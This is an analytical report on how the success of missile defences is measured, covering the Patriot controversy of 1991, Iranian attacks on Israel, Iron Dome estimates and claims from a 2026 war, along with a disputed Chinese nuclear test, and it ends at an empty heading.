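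NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a small signal from the region at the same time. The signal had strong P waves and weaker shear waves, which move the ground from side to side, as explosions tend to produce. But NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, Ben Dando, told NPR that the signal was weak and came from only one station, so it could still have been natural (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). NORSAR said it could not confirm or refute the allegation.

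Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, searched three days of the monitoring network's data for signals that standard processing might have missed. He compared the records with the wave patterns of 76 earlier events in the region, a method that can detect a familiar signal in background noise. The search found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested mining and other industrial work. Kitov identified none as a nuclear test, but no analyst had reviewed the automatic results. His search shows how many small events in the region can be missing from the official bulletin.

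The bulletin listed one event in the area that day, at 10:38 UTC, more than an hour after the alleged test. Kitov considered its magnitude of 3.87 too high for it to be mistaken for a possible test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives what is evidently the same event a magnitude of 4.1 and places it about 200 kilometres from the site. CSIS found nothing conclusive in satellite images either.

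The public evidence neither supports nor refutes the American claim. Washington may have unreleased intelligence. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that a large conventional explosion or a permitted experiment without a nuclear chain reaction could have misled American analysts. Inspectors could look for radioactive traces at the site, but the test-ban treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by nine more countries.

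The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September in an effort to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

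## The dispute over the Patriot missile in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, about 80 Iraqi ballistic missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. The US Army tried to stop them with Patriot, an anti-aircraft system adapted to shoot at missiles. It was the first missile defence used in combat. Officials said at the time that nearly every interception attempt had succeeded. By April 1992 the Army had cut its claim to 59 per cent, and two outside analysts later argued that the true figure might be zero.

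Iraq's missiles were al-Husseins, which most accounts call Scuds. Iraqi engineers had lengthened the Soviet Scud's fuel tanks and cut its warhead to about 300 kilograms, which doubled its range to 600 kilometres. The changes also weakened the missile, and most broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, so Patriot had to pick out a fast-falling warhead from a stream of debris. The interceptor was the PAC-2, an early form of the type involved in the 2026 Bahrain explosion. It was meant to explode just in front of the warhead and spray it with 50-gram metal pellets, which were effective only within about 5 to 10 metres.

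### The official figures

The official success rate was 100 per cent during the war, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. In March 1991 an Army official told Congress that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it fired at, or 96 per cent. The Army then gave separate rates for Saudi Arabia and Israel, which were 80 and 50 per cent in May 1991 and 70 and 40 per cent in April 1992.

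Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, combined these rates into overall figures. The denominator is the number of *engagements*. One engagement covers all the Patriots fired at a single Scud. The exact number is classified, but public sources indicate about 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, with an error of about two in the total. For April 1992 this gives:

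Saudi Arabia: 0.70 × 28 = 19.6

Israel: 0.40 × 16 = 6.4

Overall: 26 ÷ 44 = 59 per cent

The same method gives 69 per cent for May 1991.

Some documents give the Army's final claim as 52 per cent because they count only destroyed or disabled warheads. The 59 per cent figure also includes "mission kills", in which a Patriot supposedly pushed a warhead away from the defended area or made it explode with less than full force. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) assumed 46 engagements and calculated that the Army was claiming 24 warhead kills and three mission kills. Sullivan and colleagues put the numbers at 22 and four.

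The Army had high confidence in only 25 per cent. The House Committee on Governmental Operations describes this figure in one place as a share of the warheads Patriot targeted and in another as a share of the Scuds it intercepted. The first reading gives about 11 warheads and the second six or seven. GAO, which audited the claim, used the first reading.

### How the Army scored its engagements

Nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices scored the engagements, with help from Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 to analyse Patriot's performance. The scorers rated their confidence in each result as high, medium or low. They could not decide the outcome of two engagements, which the Army counted as failures.

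Evidence of Patriot's performance was limited. Patriot units did not normally use data recorders, apparently because the Army feared the recorders would make the system malfunction. Recorders were running in only three of about 47 engagements. Operators could print some data by pressing a button, but seldom did so during an attack.

The computer's reports of success were misleading. It recorded a probable kill when a Patriot exploded near the target's calculated position. But the programme's chief engineer told GAO that the interceptor's fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance. The computer still recorded a probable kill at that range, although the pellets had little or no chance of destroying the warhead.

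The Army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of success. This could have worked if someone had searched thoroughly after every attack. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer did most of the searching, over five days in February 1991 and 19 in March. He covered about a third of the Saudi engagements and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, by which time people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. His report nevertheless assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage from it.

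Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, defended this reasoning before Congress. He said a Scud warhead carried enough explosive to demolish most houses, so an explosion in a populated area would be unmistakable. But many of the Scuds the Army claimed as warhead kills had landed in desert, the sea or thinly populated areas.

A second document, a spreadsheet of engagements, was no better. An officer had compiled it from telephone calls to keep himself and his colleagues informed. In several cases, the crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. When the Army revised its study in 1992, it dropped the spreadsheet and added more information about ground damage.

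The mission kills were doubtful too. A 50-gram pellet striking a 300-kilogram warhead at 4 kilometres a second would change the warhead's speed by less than a metre a second. With only about 11 seconds left to fall, the warhead would land less than ten metres from where it would have hit otherwise. A larger deflection would need the blast or a change in the warhead's shape, and the Army never published evidence of either.

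GAO found that the strongest evidence, such as a recovered Scud part with Patriot damage or radar tracks of debris after the explosion, supported a warhead kill in only 9 per cent of all engagements, or about four warheads. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service had applied the Army's own method to the Army's first study and found that Patriot might have destroyed one warhead. Neither figure was an estimate of the success rate, because a Patriot could have destroyed a warhead without leaving good evidence.

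General Jay Garner, who presented the Army's case, said the Army had collected the best data it could in a war. This explains why the evidence was poor, but it does not make the 59 per cent figure more reliable.

### What the television cameras recorded

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the public dispute in the winter of 1991–92 with an article based on Israeli reports of casualties and damage. The article also led to a security investigation of him. Early in 1992 he and his colleague George Lewis began studying television footage. They had no connection with the Army or Raytheon and used no classified data. Foundations that supported work on arms control paid for the research. Postol had already criticised the use of Patriot's record to promote larger missile defences.

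News crews had filmed the attacks mainly from hotels in Riyadh and Tel Aviv and near the airfield at Dhahran. They missed some launches, and clouds hid several explosions. Lewis and Postol had no footage from King Khalid Military City, another major target. They found 33 attempted interceptions in 18 engagements, a large but non-random sample of about 38 per cent of all attempts.

In an engagement over Riyadh on 26 January, for example, a camera followed the first Patriot until its motor burned out, then found the Scud, which was glowing brightly. When the Patriot exploded, the air stopped its fireball almost at once, so they could use the fireball's centre as a fixed point for their measurements even though the camera was shaking.

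In the first frame with the fireball, the Scud was about 6 millimetres from its centre on the printed image. Nine frames later it was about 12 millimetres away. The Scud had moved 6 millimetres in nine frames, so the original gap was equal to nine frames of travel. The camera took 30 frames a second and the Scud was falling at about 2 kilometres a second, which is roughly 70 metres per frame:

9 × 70 m = 630 m

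This conversion to metres assumes that the Patriot exploded in or near the Scud's wake, which is likely because Patriots normally approached head-on. The camera filmed the Scud's path at an angle, but this shortened the gap and the Scud's movement on the screen in the same proportion, so it does not affect the conversion.

The main limitation was the time between frames. A Patriot could explode just after one frame, and the Scud could travel almost 70 metres before the next. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified at the congressional hearing, argued that a successful interception would therefore nearly always look like a late explosion behind the target. He was right about the delay, but it explains only one frame of travel. In the Riyadh example, it would reduce the miss from 630 metres to 560. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least about three frames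 of travel, and the average gap was about ten frames.

If the fireball covered the Scud in a video frame, the analysts could not tell from that frame whether the Patriot had hit it, so they watched what emerged from the fireball. In an engagement on 26 January, the second Patriot exploded 1.3 seconds after the first, and its fireball covered the warhead. The warhead continued, apparently unaffected, and exploded on wasteland 11 seconds later. It caused no reported damage or casualties, and the Army apparently scored the engagement as a success.

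On the previous night a Patriot had almost certainly hit a Scud over Riyadh. The Scud came out of the fireball much brighter and then broke apart. But three camera views showed a flash from the ground 4.23 seconds later, which fits the time the warhead would have taken to fall. Lewis and Postol thought the Patriot's pellets had probably struck the Scud's body behind the warhead. About ten seconds after this interception attempt, another Scud demolished an Interior Ministry building. One Patriot had missed it, and a second exploded in the air 1.1 seconds after the Scud hit the ground.

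Of the 33 attempts, 25 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, but each time the warhead kept falling, something exploded on the ground, or both. Lewis and Postol concluded that Patriot's success rate was very low, "possibly even zero". They acknowledged that they could not calculate the actual rate because their footage covered only about half the engagements.

Israeli evidence also suggested that Patriot intercepted few Scuds. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told Congress that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two others. In 1993 Israel's wartime defence minister and military chief of staff said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The Army's estimate of a 40 per cent success rate would mean six or seven interceptions.

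The Army refused to use the footage to score engagements. Analysts at its White Sands Missile Range had reviewed 140 tapes supplied by Raytheon and decided the tapes contained nothing useful about Patriot's performance. But almost all were edited news broadcasts, and the analysts mistook the second Patriot explosion on 26 January for part of the Scud breaking up.

### The physicists' panel

The American Physical Society appointed a panel in 1993 to examine the technical arguments. Jeremiah Sullivan of the University of Illinois chaired it, and two of its members worked at American nuclear weapons laboratories. The panel had no access to classified data. It watched the tapes but did not repeat the measurements, so it could endorse the method but not every number.

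Sullivan and colleagues agreed that the slow cameras could not measure miss distances precisely but could reveal large misses. They also tested whether the bright object at the front of the debris was the warhead. The object took about 12 seconds to fall from the usual interception height, which is consistent with a warhead. An empty fuel tank would have taken 25 to 50 seconds.

The panel disagreed with Lewis and Postol about why the Scuds were so bright. Friction with the air would not have made them hot enough, so something was probably burning. The panel also couldn't explain why the Patriot fireballs appeared to be as much as 400 metres wide, when a test photograph showed one about 25 metres wide. One member, O'Dean Judd, supported the overall conclusions but had reservations about identifying the bright object as the warhead.

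By this time Lewis and Postol had more footage and had scored 29 engagements. They counted 28 failures and one Scud that might have landed outside the defended area. The Army's 59 per cent success rate implied only 18 failures in the whole war, so the two sets of scores could not both be right, even if Patriot had succeeded in every unfilmed engagement. Sullivan and colleagues therefore didn't need to assume that the filmed engagements were typical.

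They then removed every engagement with neither extensive ground damage nor a flash on the ground. This left 19 failures, still one more than the Army's total. The difference could disappear if the Army had correctly scored one of these warheads as deflected. But Patriot would then have had to succeed in nearly all of the other 25 engagements, which the panel considered extremely unlikely.

The panel could not test the Army's scores one by one because they were classified, but it concluded that the Army should have used the footage and that relying on the absence of ground damage as evidence could have inflated the success rate. It also criticised the Army for leaving the assessment to the programme office and the manufacturer, because both had too much at stake.

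### Raytheon's reply

Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) defended Patriot in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. Robert Stein and John Kantelis worked for Raytheon, and Zimmerman was the physicist who had criticised the video method in 1992. They argued that Lewis and Postol had chosen a success criterion that Patriot could hardly ever meet. An engagement counted as a success only if it caused no serious ground damage, showed a fireball covering the Scud, changed the Scud's path or appearance, and produced no flash on the ground. One Scud on the tapes passed all four tests, but Lewis and Postol still scored it as a failure.

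Stein and colleagues sorted the 29 engagements by the best evidence of failure in each:

| Best evidence of failure | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Extensive ground damage | 8 |
| Clear misses | 4 |
| Bright object leaving the fireball | 3 |
| Flash on the ground | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

They accepted only the first eight as certain failures. They said a few pellets could wreck a fuse or puncture a warhead's casing without changing the warhead's course, so a bright object that kept falling did not prove that the warhead still worked. This is a fair objection to three of the scores, but it doesn't show that success was impossible to detect, because a disabled warhead should have reached the ground without exploding. After filmed interception attempts, the cameras followed ten Scuds to or almost to the ground and recorded flashes from nine.

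The tenth Scud was the one that had passed all four tests. Its warhead did not explode, and the Army credited Patriot with disabling it. Lewis and Postol, citing an Israeli source, blamed a defective fuse. At least one Scud that no Patriot had engaged also failed to explode, so an unexploded warhead is not enough to show that Patriot disabled it.

#### Flashes without explosions

Stein and colleagues also argued that a flash could come from a heavy object hitting the ground at high speed rather than from a warhead. They estimated that an intact Scud would release 2,300 million joules on impact, about twice the energy of its explosive. The panel's table gives 2,700 million for an intact Scud but only 74 million for a warhead that has separated from the missile, compared with 1,100 million from the explosive. Nobody had found footage of an intact Scud reaching the ground.

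A better answer in the reply is that metal cubes weighing only 7.5 grams had produced bright flashes on impact in laboratory tests, and the news cameras could not measure the energy of a distant flash. Sullivan and colleagues had also relied on the Army's report of only three duds among the engaged Scuds. According to Stein and colleagues, the Army used "dud" only for warheads recovered in recognisable condition, and others had left small craters without exploding. If so, the panel was wrong to assume that every other warhead had exploded. Extensive ground damage confirmed six of the 18 recorded flashes but none of the other twelve.

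#### Misses that might be hits

Stein and colleagues challenged Lewis and Postol's findings of clear misses with a constructed example, in which a Patriot passed within 10 metres of a Scud, crossing its path at 30 degrees. A camera looking almost along the Scud's path, 7 degrees from it, showed a gap of 3.8 frames of travel, which Lewis and Postol would have called a clear miss.

The example works because the Scud was falling at only 1 kilometre a second and the camera angle made each frame's movement look very short:

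1,000 m/s ÷ 30 × sin 7° ≈ 4 m

An apparent gap of 3.8 frames was therefore only about 15 metres. But Lewis and Postol's average gap of ten frames, seen from the same camera, would mean a distance of at least 37 metres after allowing one frame for the delay, far outside the pellets' effective range. The example shows that a limit of three frames was too low for some camera angles, but the typical clear miss would still be a miss. The panel reported that only one of the 32 attempts it reviewed was filmed nearly head-on.

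Stein and colleagues said that investigators had recovered debris with Patriot damage from two of the four engagements in their "clear misses" row. Outsiders could not check this, because the Army had not released its individual scores. Even if the claim was correct, holes in a Scud's body do not mean that its warhead was disabled.

#### Damage in Israel

Raytheon's side thought that Patriot should get credit for reducing harm, whether or not it destroyed the warhead. Stein and colleagues calculated that casualties and destroyed buildings in Israel fell by 33 to 57 per cent after Patriot arrived, depending on the statistics used, a range consistent with the Army's 40 per cent figure. Postol had used the same reports to argue that damage increased, though he accepted that the change was not statistically significant. A later study by Steve Fetter, Lewis and Lisbeth Gronlund found that the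 evidence did not show a significant reduction in casualties. Fewer than one Scud in four caused casualties or serious damage, so the result could change depending on where a handful of missiles landed.

Supporters have also credited Patriot with reassuring Israelis and helping to keep Israel out of the war. Patriot could have done both without destroying any warheads, so these benefits are not evidence for any claimed number of interceptions.

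### What the evidence ruled out

The upper limit on Patriot's success rate depends on which video evidence of failure is accepted. The limits below assume 44 engagements and count every engagement without accepted evidence of failure as a success. The second row has 14 failures, not 12, because it includes two engagements that Stein and colleagues listed under ground flashes but in which, according to the panel, every filmed Patriot had clearly missed.

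| Evidence accepted | Failures | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive ground damage | 8 | 82% |
| Also engagements with only clear misses | 14 | 68% |
| Also flashes on the ground | 23 | 48% |
| All of Lewis and Postol's failures | 28 | 36% |

The eight failures that even Raytheon's engineers accepted refute the Army's figure of 96 per cent. In 1992 the auditors could conclude only that the Army's evidence did not support its claims. The figure of 69 per cent from May 1991 is just above the limit in the second row, but correcting an error of one or two in the number of engagements could bring it within that limit. The Army had abandoned that figure anyway.

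The Army's evidence does not support the 59 per cent figure, which is very probably false. The figure fits the ground damage and the clear misses only if Patriot succeeded in nearly every other engagement. If most of the flashes were exploding warheads, as the panel believed, the figure is wrong. The same applies to the 52 per cent figure for destroyed warheads.

A success rate of zero is possible but unproven. Lewis and Postol left about 15 engagements unscored, and the evidence for a few of the 28 failures they counted is weak. GAO's 9 per cent does not settle the rate either, because it measures how often the Army had good evidence of success, although it is sometimes quoted as Patriot's true success rate.

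A better estimate would have required combining the footage with the Army's classified records for each engagement. In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to do this. The Pentagon declined in May, saying another review would add little to its understanding of Patriot's performance and be of little use for future upgrades. Even full access might not have produced a reliable rate, because nobody could recover radar data that the Patriot units had failed to record or search craters that had been filled in. By 1993 the Army had reportedly fitted digital recorders to the Patriots it sent to Kuwait.

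## Interception rates from counts of launches and impacts

Lewis and Postol assessed Patriot's performance in 1991 by examining individual interception attempts. An analyst who cannot do that can instead count how many missiles remain at each stage of an attack, from launch to impact.

1. *Launched*: all the missiles the attacker fired.
2. *Failed in flight*: missiles that broke down on their own. The defence gets no credit for these.
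3. *Arrived*: missiles that came within reach of the defences.
4. *Aimed at defended places*: arrivals that the defenders had reason to stop. They may ignore a missile heading for empty desert.
5. *Struck*: missiles that hit those places.

The last two stages give the rate:

interception rate = 1 − (missiles that struck ÷ arrivals aimed at defended places)

This method counts a missile as intercepted if it breaks up on its way down and leaves no crater, or if nobody reports its crater. Both errors overstate the interception rate, while mistaking fallen debris for an impact understates it.

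### Iran's attack of 1 October 2024

Iran fired only ballistic missiles at Israel that evening. Israel's Arrow-3 and the US Navy's SM-3 interceptors engaged them in space, during midcourse flight. Israel's Arrow-2 and David's Sling then engaged the remaining missiles inside the atmosphere.

Sam Lair, one of the researchers who studied the Bahrain explosion, reconstructed the attack in Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*. His main evidence was a video that the photographer Zaid al-Abbadi took from a suburb of Amman, Jordan, facing west towards Israel. Lair stacked the video's frames to follow the missiles towards five target areas and count those that had survived the midcourse phase. He took the number of launches from official statements. For impacts he relied mostly on a list in Fetter and Wright (2025), *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, which draws on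 satellite images and news reports.

| Stage | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 200 | American and Iranian statements |
| Failed while the motor was burning | 20 | Launches minus the Israeli count |
| Entered the midcourse phase | 180 | Israeli statements |
| Lost in midcourse | 15 | Israeli count minus the video count |
| Arrived | 165 | Video |
| Struck | about 45 | Satellite images, news reports, videos |
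| Stopped or lost on the way down | about 120 | Arrivals minus impacts |

The interceptors in space stopped at most 15 of 180 missiles, or 8 per cent. This is a maximum because some of the 15 may have failed on their own. The estimate is also imprecise because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If Lair's count of 165 was wrong by 5 per cent, the number lost in midcourse could be from 7 to 23.

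About 120 of the 165 arriving missiles, or 73 per cent, did not strike. A 5 per cent error in the video count would change this figure by less than two percentage points. But the figure is an interception rate only if every arriving missile was heading for a place Israel was trying to defend.

### Why another estimate is higher

Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland and David Wright of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the defences had stopped 80 to 85 per cent of the missiles they engaged. For the October attack, Fetter and Wright considered only the area around Tel Aviv, including Tel Nof airbase, because Israel would almost certainly have tried to stop every missile heading for so many people.

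The same video showed 45 to 55 missiles descending there. Fetter and Wright added five to ten that the interceptors in space might already have destroyed, which gave 50 to 65 threatening missiles. They found at least nine or ten impacts:

1 − 10 ÷ 50 = 80 per cent

1 − 9 ÷ 65 = 86 per cent

Lair also calculated an interception rate of about 80 per cent for Tel Aviv. He included a missile that fell into the sea near the headquarters of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. News reports missed it because it did no damage, but it appeared in videos on social media. Including it changed the rate by two or three percentage points. The two estimates are not independent, since Lair used Fetter and Wright's impact data and they used videos he shared.

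Lair put the interception rate at Nevatim, an airbase in the south, at only 65 per cent. At least 32 missiles hit the base, so his rate implies about 91 arrivals, more than half the national total. This is why the national rate is well below Tel Aviv's.

The attack may have overwhelmed the defences at Nevatim. Or Israel may have saved its interceptors, since an airbase has a lot of open ground and the attack did not close this one. If Israel let 17 of the 91 missiles fall and engaged the other 74 with the same 80 per cent success as at Tel Aviv, about 15 of those would have got through, for a total of 32. Ignoring fewer than one missile in five would therefore explain the whole difference. Neither Israel nor the United States has published a list of the missiles it engaged, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

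The number 165 appears in both analyses with different meanings. Fetter and Wright took Israel's count of 181 to be all launches and subtracted about 10 per cent for failures, leaving about 165 successful launches. Lair thought Israel had counted only the missiles that survived launch, and his 165 are those that arrived. The disagreement does not affect Fetter and Wright's Tel Aviv estimate, which does not use this number.

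### Thirty interceptors and fifteen missing missiles

Lair identified 18 Arrow-3 launches in the video, because he could see the first stage burn out and the second ignite. The US Navy said it had fired a dozen interceptors, which brought the total to 30. With 15 missiles lost in midcourse, the success rate appears to be 50 per cent, but that depends on how many interceptors the defenders fired at each missile.

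| | One interceptor per missile | Two interceptors per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles engaged | 30 | 15 |
| Missiles stopped | 15 | 15 |
| Success rate per engagement | 50% | 100% |
| Missiles stopped per interceptor fired | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the same in both cases, but it estimates an interceptor's chance of success only in the first. When a defender fires two interceptors at one missile and the first destroys it, the second has nothing left to hit, so even perfect interceptors would stop an average of only half a missile each.

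If each interceptor had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, each pair would have a 75 per cent chance, and all fifteen pairs would succeed in only about one in 75 attacks. A perfect record with pairs would therefore suggest that each interceptor's chance was considerably better than 50 per cent. Lair thinks the defenders probably fired in pairs but calls this "a genuine guess".

Fetter and Wright made a similar conversion for the defences as a whole. If Israel and the United States fired two interceptors at each missile, an overall interception rate of 80 to 85 per cent would mean that each interceptor had a 55 to 60 per cent chance of stopping its target.

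### How many Iranian missiles failed

American officials said that half of the missiles in Iran's first direct attack on Israel, on 13 April 2024, failed before they reached the country. Many accounts use this figure as a general failure rate for Iran's missiles. Lair corrects its use for the October attack in Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*.

Lair's first evidence is the difference between the official counts. The Pentagon and Iranian commanders said Iran had fired about 200 missiles in October, while Israel said about 180. American satellites can detect the heat of a launch within seconds, but Israeli radars detect a missile only after it has climbed some way. Lair inferred that the missing 20, or 10 per cent, had failed before the radars could detect them. Both totals are round numbers, so the difference is uncertain.

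He and his colleagues also located launch videos from five parts of Iran, which showed 45 or 46 missiles taking off, of which four failed. That is a failure rate of about 9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 21 per cent. The videos don't show each missile's whole powered flight, so some later failures may not appear, but the observed rate is still far below 50 per cent.

The American officials' April figure includes missiles that failed at any point before reaching their targets, whereas Lair's 10 per cent for October covers only failures soon after launch. If all 15 missiles lost in midcourse had also failed on their own, the October failure rate would rise to 17.5 per cent. Iran used many old liquid-fuelled missiles in April and relied more on modern solid-fuelled ones in October, which probably explains the improvement.

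Using the wrong failure rate would badly distort an estimate of Israel's interception rate. An analyst who assumed that half of the 200 missiles fired in October had failed would count 45 impacts among 100 arrivals and calculate that Israel had intercepted 55 per cent.

Ignoring missile failures causes the opposite error, overstating the interception rate. In April Iran fired 110 to 130 ballistic missiles, and nine or ten struck Israel. If half failed, 50 to 70 threatened Israel (Fetter and Wright's rounded range), and the interception rate was 80 to 87 per cent. Counting the failed missiles as interceptions would raise it to between 91 and 93 per cent.

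An Israeli military spokesperson claimed a 99 per cent interception rate for the April attack, but that figure covered drones as well as missiles. Aircraft shot down essentially all of the 200 or more drones, which were much slower than the missiles. Fetter and Wright calculated that if Iran had launched 220 drones and 110 ballistic missiles, Israel and its allies would have intercepted 97 per cent of them, including those that failed in flight.

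### Iron Dome

Iron Dome protects Israel from short-range rockets, which militants in Gaza have fired by the thousand. Its radar predicts where each rocket will land. The system fires only at those that threaten a populated area, so its success rate excludes most of the rockets.

Michael Armstrong, an operations researcher at Brock University in Canada, examined the record in Armstrong (2018), *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel*. The Israeli army counted 3,356 rockets in the first four weeks of the 2014 Gaza war. Of these, 475 fell short, 2,187 landed in open areas, 116 hit populated areas and Iron Dome intercepted 578. The official rate comes from the last two numbers:

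578 ÷ (578 + 116) = 83 per cent

Other reports based on Israeli sources gave about 90 per cent for the same war. The army did not define a populated area, and the definition can greatly affect the rate. In the 2012 Gaza war the army reported 421 interceptions and 58 hits on urban areas, a rate of 88 per cent. Israeli police counted 109 urban hits, which would reduce the rate to 79 per cent.

#### Postol's estimate

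Theodore Postol studied photographs and videos of Iron Dome interceptors' smoke trails. An interceptor explodes beside an incoming rocket and sprays it with fragments. Postol argued that the interceptor can destroy the rocket's warhead only if it approaches from the front, because fragments from the side or rear hit little more than an empty motor tube and the warhead still falls and explodes.

Tucker, in *This Scientist Explains Why Israel's Iron Dome Is Overrated*, reproduces his calculation. Postol assumed that 20 per cent of engagements were head-on, that these had a 30 to 60 per cent chance of destroying the warhead, and that the rest had none:

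0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent

0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent

Postol thought the true share of head-on engagements was below 20 per cent, so he put the success rate at about 5 per cent or less. He called the calculation a "guesstimate". He had no measurements of how close the interceptors came to their targets, and the filmed engagements were not a random sample. Another analyst, Richard Lloyd, used the same kind of evidence and estimated 30 to 40 per cent. The method depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the fragments.

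If Iron Dome hardly ever worked, something else had to explain why so few Israelis died. Postol credited warnings and shelters, and JTA's *Iron Dome ineffective says MIT scientist* (2014) reports that he also credited the small size of the rockets. He proposed that Israel settle the argument by publishing verifiable insurance claims, which would be a good test because rockets that got through would damage buildings even if everyone was in a shelter.

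#### Separating interceptors from shelters

Armstrong used the fact that interceptors protect both people and property, while sirens and shelters protect mainly people. If only the shelters had improved, injuries would have fallen while property claims per rocket stayed about the same.

He compared the 2014 war with the Gaza war of 2008–09, before Israel had Iron Dome. Property claims fell from 2.39 to 1.16 for each rocket that reached Israel. The 2014 rockets had larger warheads, so he also corrected for the average area their blasts would affect, which had risen from 5.12 to 6.05 on his scale:

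(1.16 ÷ 2.39) × (5.12 ÷ 6.05) ≈ 0.41

Claims per rocket were therefore 59 per cent lower than in the earlier war. They were 75 per cent lower than in the 2006 Lebanon war. Armstrong took these two figures as a range for the share of dangerous rockets that Iron Dome intercepted in 2014.

Deaths and injuries per rocket fell further, to about 10 per cent of the 2008–09 level. Interceptions could explain a fall to 41 per cent, and Armstrong attributed the rest to civil defence. On this estimate, better warnings and shelters cut the remaining casualties by about three-quarters, so a low casualty count alone is weak evidence of how well the interceptors worked. By 2014 more than 70 per cent of Israeli homes had a shelter, and the army had divided the country into many more warning zones so sirens could be more precise.

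The results for 2012 were much less favourable to Iron Dome. Claims per rocket were 32 per cent lower than in Lebanon but 10 per cent higher than in the 2008–09 war. Iron Dome may have intercepted up to a third of the dangerous rockets, or it may have intercepted so few that other changes hid the effect.

This evidence is indirect. Armstrong had to estimate the mix of warheads, and he assumed that without Iron Dome each rocket would have caused about as much damage as in earlier wars. If militants aimed less well in 2014, he overestimated the interceptors' effect. Even so, a success rate of 5 per cent is hard to reconcile with a fall of 59 per cent or more in property claims. Postol's estimate is very probably too low for 2014, though Armstrong's results do not rule out a low rate in 2012.

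The official rate of 83 to 90 per cent for 2014 may still be correct. Armstrong's range covers all dangerous rockets, including those heading for places without an Iron Dome battery, so it should be lower than the rate for the rockets the batteries engaged. But no outside count confirms the official figure.

### Israel's 86 per cent for June 2025

Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war in June 2025. The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* put the interception rate for Iranian ballistic missiles at around 90 per cent. On 1 July the Israeli defence ministry announced a rate of 86 per cent. Binnie's *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted* reports that this was the first precise figure Israel had released for its ballistic missile defences.

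The ministry calculated its interception rate as a share of the missiles Iran launched. The Alma Center, an Israeli research group, counted 525 launches in its *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front* and said that 50 to 60 missiles had struck the home front. A rate of 86 per cent would mean that the defences intercepted about 452 missiles and did not stop the other 73. Subtracting the reported impacts leaves only 13 to 23 missiles that failed or fell elsewhere. If 10 per cent had failed soon after launch, as in October 2024, there would have been about 50 such failures. The figures are more consistent if Israel again reported the missiles its radars detected as launches.

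*Shallow Ramparts*, an American analysis from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, gives about 500 launches and 50 to 60 identified impacts, which implies that 88 to 90 per cent did not strike. This supports the official figure, but Israeli military censorship restricts reporting on hits on bases, so any public list of impacts may be incomplete.

Researchers at Oregon State University made a more independent check, using satellite radar to look for changes in buildings. They found signs that six missiles had hit five Israeli military sites without any public report. Avaz's *Satelitski snimci otkrivaju istinu*, which relays the Daily Telegraph's account, says these were in addition to 36 known hits. Six more impacts are consistent with the 86 per cent figure, which already allows for 13 to 23 more than the Alma Center's public count. The outside evidence therefore broadly supports Israel's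 claim but does not confirm the exact number.

The average does not show how results changed during the war. *Did Iran find a way to overcome Israel's missile shield?* (Linn, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the share of missiles getting through doubled from 8 to 16 per cent. Israel may have been saving interceptors, or Iran may have improved its tactics or used better missiles.

The higher rate in 2025 does not show that the interceptors had improved since October 2024. Israeli aircraft were attacking Iran's launchers, and Iran's salvos were all smaller than the one in October. The United States had also sent two batteries of THAAD, another system for intercepting ballistic missiles.

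During the war The Jerusalem Post reported a 95 per cent interception rate that included hundreds of drones. By the Alma Center's count, Israel intercepted 982 of about 1,000 drones, and adding them to the missiles raises the rate from 86 to 94 per cent.

### Claims from the 2026 war

Launches and impacts are harder to count in the war that began on 28 February 2026 because Iran fired at more than a dozen countries. By 10 March the United Arab Emirates (UAE) claimed to have intercepted 94 per cent of drones and 99 per cent of missiles, according to a later article by Armstrong. At about the same time, the UAE stopped publishing the number of interceptions and reported only the missiles and drones it detected, so outsiders cannot calculate an interception rate for the rest of the war from its announcements.

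CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* said the Gulf states' totals probably included American interceptions, but could not confirm this. It found the Gulf states' interception rates consistent with Ukraine's when Ukraine has enough interceptors, which makes the claims plausible but does not verify them.

If the 99 per cent rate had continued, the 378 ballistic missiles that the UAE reported over four weeks should have produced only about four impacts, few enough for analysts to check with good satellite images. Antena 3's *Imaginile din satelit arată că Iranul a lovit 20 de obiective militare*, relaying a BBC investigation, reports damage to missile defence batteries at two airbases in the UAE. Nobody can compare this damage with the claim for early March without knowing when each hit occurred and whether a missile or a drone caused it, and both UAE rates remain unsupported.

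#### JINSA's figure of over 90 per cent

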